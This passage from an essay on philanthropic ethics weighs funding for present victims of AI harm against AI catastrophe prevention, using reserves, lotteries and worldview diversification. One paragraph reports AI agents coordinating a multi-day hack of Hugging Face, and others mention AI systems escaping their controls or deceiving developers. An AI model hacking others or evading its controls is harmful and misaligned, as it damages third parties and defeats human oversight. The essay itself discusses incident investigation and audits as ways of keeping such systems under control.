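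Regret means little if the foundation only expresses it in a sentence in its annual report. In the lunch example, you can do something about the moral remainder. The foundation could likewise find out each year how many of the chatbot users had died, publish the number beside its successes, and have its trustees take that number into account when they reconsider the grant.

### A reserved fifth and a one-in-five lottery

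The foundation could also move some of the money. If it reserves a share *s* of its ten million dollars for present victims, and each programme's results are proportional to its budget, the expected number of lives saved is:

200*s* + 800(1 − *s*) = 800 − 600*s*

Reserving a fifth of the budget for present victims saves 40 chatbot users for certain and 640 people in expectation. The expected total is 680 instead of 800, or 120 fewer. That fifth goes to present victims even though spending it on them saves fewer people in expectation, so the reserve answers premise 1 directly.

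A *weighted lottery* gives the larger group a better chance of winning, unlike Taurek's coin toss. In one version, each group's chance is proportional to the number of people the budget would save in it. Here, present victims would have a one in five chance (200/1,000) of getting the whole budget. The expected number of people saved is again 680 (0.2 × 200 + 0.8 × 800).

Under both schemes, each of the 20,000 users in crisis also has the same 1 in 500 chance that the foundation's money saves her, and each person alive has the same 1 in 12.5 million chance that it saves them from a catastrophe. But under the reserve, the trustees could tell the users that part of the money was set aside for people in their position, whereas after the draw they would have to say, four times in five, that the users had a fair chance and lost. Even if the trustees held the draw every year for ten years, there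 would be an 11 per cent chance that present victims never won.

Some people would still prefer the lottery, because nobody loses merely for being in the smaller group. Badano reports that Daniels saw the conflict between fair chances and best results as one that theories of justice can't settle. But the lottery still uses the totals as weights, so it softens premise 1 without removing it.

Both schemes look very different if the foundation counts possible people. Reserving a fifth would then save about 200 million fewer lives in expectation, a loss of five million for each chatbot user it saves. Strong longtermists will find this appalling. Adjusting the lottery to the new totals would give present victims a 1 in 5 million chance of winning and reduce the expected number of lives saved by only about 200. But each user's chance of being saved would fall to 1 in 500 million, and telling her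 that this was a fair chance would be more insulting than offering her nothing.

### A funder that divides its money

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has for a decade divided its money among different worldviews as a matter of principle. Karnofsky, who was running the organisation at the time, explained the policy in *Worldview Diversification* (2016). He used "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving, such as helping the global poor or preventing catastrophes.

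His first argument depends on *diminishing returns*, which means that each extra dollar does less good than the one before. He guessed that for causes such as AI risk, beyond some tens of millions of dollars a year, ten times the money would do only about twice as much good. If the foundation's programmes followed that curve throughout, a reserved fifth would cost much less, or nothing:

| Returns to extra money | Expected lives, no reserve | Expected lives, a fifth reserved |
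|---|---|---|
| Constant for both programmes | 800 | 680 |
| Diminishing for the catastrophe programme only | 800 | 788 |
| Diminishing for both programmes | 800 | 871 |

In the last case, a funder who cared only about the total would still divide the money, giving present victims about an eighth of it. But the funder would be using the same method, so this division does not answer a critic who objects to the method. The share also depends on the size of the funder. Ten million dollars hardly affects a field that receives hundreds of millions, so a small foundation's first and last dollars do nearly the same amount of good, though other people's spending may already have reduced that amount.

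Diminishing returns also do little to persuade someone who counts possible people. On the same curve, the reserve still means about 65 million fewer expected lives. Karnofsky accepted that the argument fails if one worldview's opportunities are orders of magnitude better than the others'.

His second argument avoids this comparison. People with incompatible values who don't yet know which of them will be rich might agree that whoever gets most of the money will spend some of it on the others' causes. If ten times the money does only twice the good, the rich one loses at most half of what she could have achieved by her own standards, and the others gain a great deal. A longtermist could accept this without deciding how many possible lives a chatbot user is worth. But he may ask why an agreement that nobody made should bind him. The agreement is also between donors with different worldviews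 and doesn't include the people in danger.

Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, the current statement of its policy, names four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and one that includes animals. The organisation's main argument for the policy is now that there may be no common scale on which to compare them. It therefore divides money largely by how credible it finds each worldview, admits that this will not maximise impact by any single standard, and claims no precise formula. Yet its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says that it has tried to equalise the good done by the last dollar within cause areas and "sometimes across" them. To do that across worldviews, it would need some common scale.

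Coefficient Giving commits large sums to both AI safety and global health. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports $168 million for AI safety work in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and a path to more than $1 billion in 2026. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, puts Coefficient Giving's 2026 commitment to programmes recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, at $1 billion, and the total through 2028 at $4.5 billion. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, global health has received the largest share of Tuna and Moskovitz's giving so far.

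Very little of this helps Lipps. The GiveWell money pays for aid such as mosquito nets in Nigeria and vaccinations in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The people it helps are in danger now, but AI has not harmed them. At $4,000 a life, ten million dollars' worth of bednets would save 2,500 people, more than either of the foundation's programmes. A funder that reserves money for present people and spends it where it saves the most lives will therefore put AI victims second again, this time behind children with malaria. To justify a share for AI victims in particular, advocates need a different reason, such as a wrong that someone ought to repair.

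*A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* describes another drawback of fixed shares. Suppose a funder has ten million dollars a year. Each million given to the catastrophe programme saves 80 expected lives this year and 40 next year, while each million given to the victims' programme saves 20 this year and 40 next year. Reserving two million for present victims each year would save 120 of them, and the rest of the budget would save 960 people in expectation. Giving present victims nothing this year and four million next year would raise those totals to 160 and 1,040. Both causes gain, but the 40 people whom this year's reserve would have saved die. The change is a clear improvement only if we treat present victims as a cause whose losses this year can be made up next year, rather than as particular people.

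### Work that helps both groups

Some programmes might let the foundation avoid part of this choice. *Incident reporting* means requiring companies to tell a public body when their AI systems cause harm or nearly do so. In an *audit*, outsiders test a system or inspect how a company runs it. A chatbot company might have to report both suicides linked to its product and any case in which its systems escaped their controls. The same inspectors could follow up both, and could learn from the suicide cases whether the company was likely to admit that a system had escaped.

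Research on recent incidents can serve both purposes too. Coefficient Giving says that a senior researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, helped investigate how OpenAI's agents had coordinated a hack of the company Hugging Face over several days. The attack had already happened, but the investigation also bears on how people might keep more powerful systems under control. Coefficient Giving has also looked for projects between its two main causes. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes Coefficient Giving's offer of $10–30 million for work on how advanced AI will affect health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries.

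The overlap between the two kinds of work is limited. A rule against arresting anyone on a face match alone would have helped Lipps, but it would not help anyone control a superintelligent machine. Research on whether a model deceives its developers won't free people who were wrongly jailed, and neither kind of work compensates people for what they have already lost.

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp accept that work on present accountability and work on long-term safety could in theory inform each other. They think this stops being possible when longtermists multiply small probabilities by endless future generations, because "one framework is designed to override the other". They also suggest that human rights violations could weaken democracy until governments cannot cooperate against a catastrophe.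 They concede that their charge that longtermists neglect such risks needs empirical research.

Whether they are right about the clash depends on which lives the funder counts. Suppose a ten-million-dollar audit programme does 90 per cent as much against catastrophe as the specialised programme and half as much for present victims. If the funder counts only living people, the audit programme saves 820 expected lives (720 + 100), more than either alternative. If the funder also counts possible people, choosing the audit programme gives up 100 million expected lives to save 100 present victims. Such a funder will support shared work only if it takes practically nothing away from the effort against catastrophe.

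### Better words, same grants

A sceptical victim may suspect that most of these remedies are public relations. The foundation could publish its reasons, invite her to a hearing, express regret and then fund what it would have funded anyway. Badano makes a related complaint that under accountability for reasonableness, many considerations count as relevant but there is no rule for weighing them. Decisions therefore come down to intuition, and vested interests or habit can influence them undetected. If some of the trustees held shares in AI companies, the victim could not tell from a published list of considerations whether the shares had influenced them.

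Daniels and Sabin also expect an open process to make decisions more acceptable to the people affected, according to *Does accountability for reasonableness work?*, a plan for testing the framework in the English health service. If an open process makes even bad decisions more acceptable, a foundation could use the hearings to calm people it ought to be helping.

One minor reason Coefficient Giving gives for supporting several causes is that it helps outsiders understand its consistent concern for others. Critics could use this to argue that its global health funding is partly publicity. They would be right if this were its main reason, but $4.5 billion would be far too much to spend just to make a good impression.

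An outsider can test the foundation's sincerity by looking at its record. If victims have appealed against 30 decisions in ten years and the trustees have changed none, the trustees probably don't take appeals seriously. The trustees could also say in advance what would change their minds, such as an estimate that puts the victims' programme above 800 lives. Consistently funding the catastrophe programme would not by itself show that they are insincere, because they might have had good reasons each time.

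### Paying lives for a better message

The opposite objection is that the remedies go too far. Charles Fried found it odd to symbolise our concern for life by saving fewer lives, and the reserve would save 120 fewer lives in expectation. If the trustees adopt it to look less callous, they are letting people face a greater risk of death for the sake of the foundation's reputation. That would be disrespectful to the 8 billion, and would show little respect for the 40 whom the reserve saves.

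The objection is strongest against a lottery that trustees hold only for show. It is weaker against the reserve, because that money would help the 40 survivors whatever message it sent. The trustees might reserve the money because each user in crisis faces a far greater danger than anyone else, or because the companies and police forces responsible have abandoned the victims. Either would be a reason to help these people even if nobody found out.

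If we count only living people, the reserve lowers each person's chance of rescue from a catastrophe by 1 in 50 million. The trustees could tell any of them, "We gave up that chance of rescuing you so that 40 people in great danger would certainly live." Many people would probably accept this reason, but few would accept being told that the trustees did it to make their critics think better of them.
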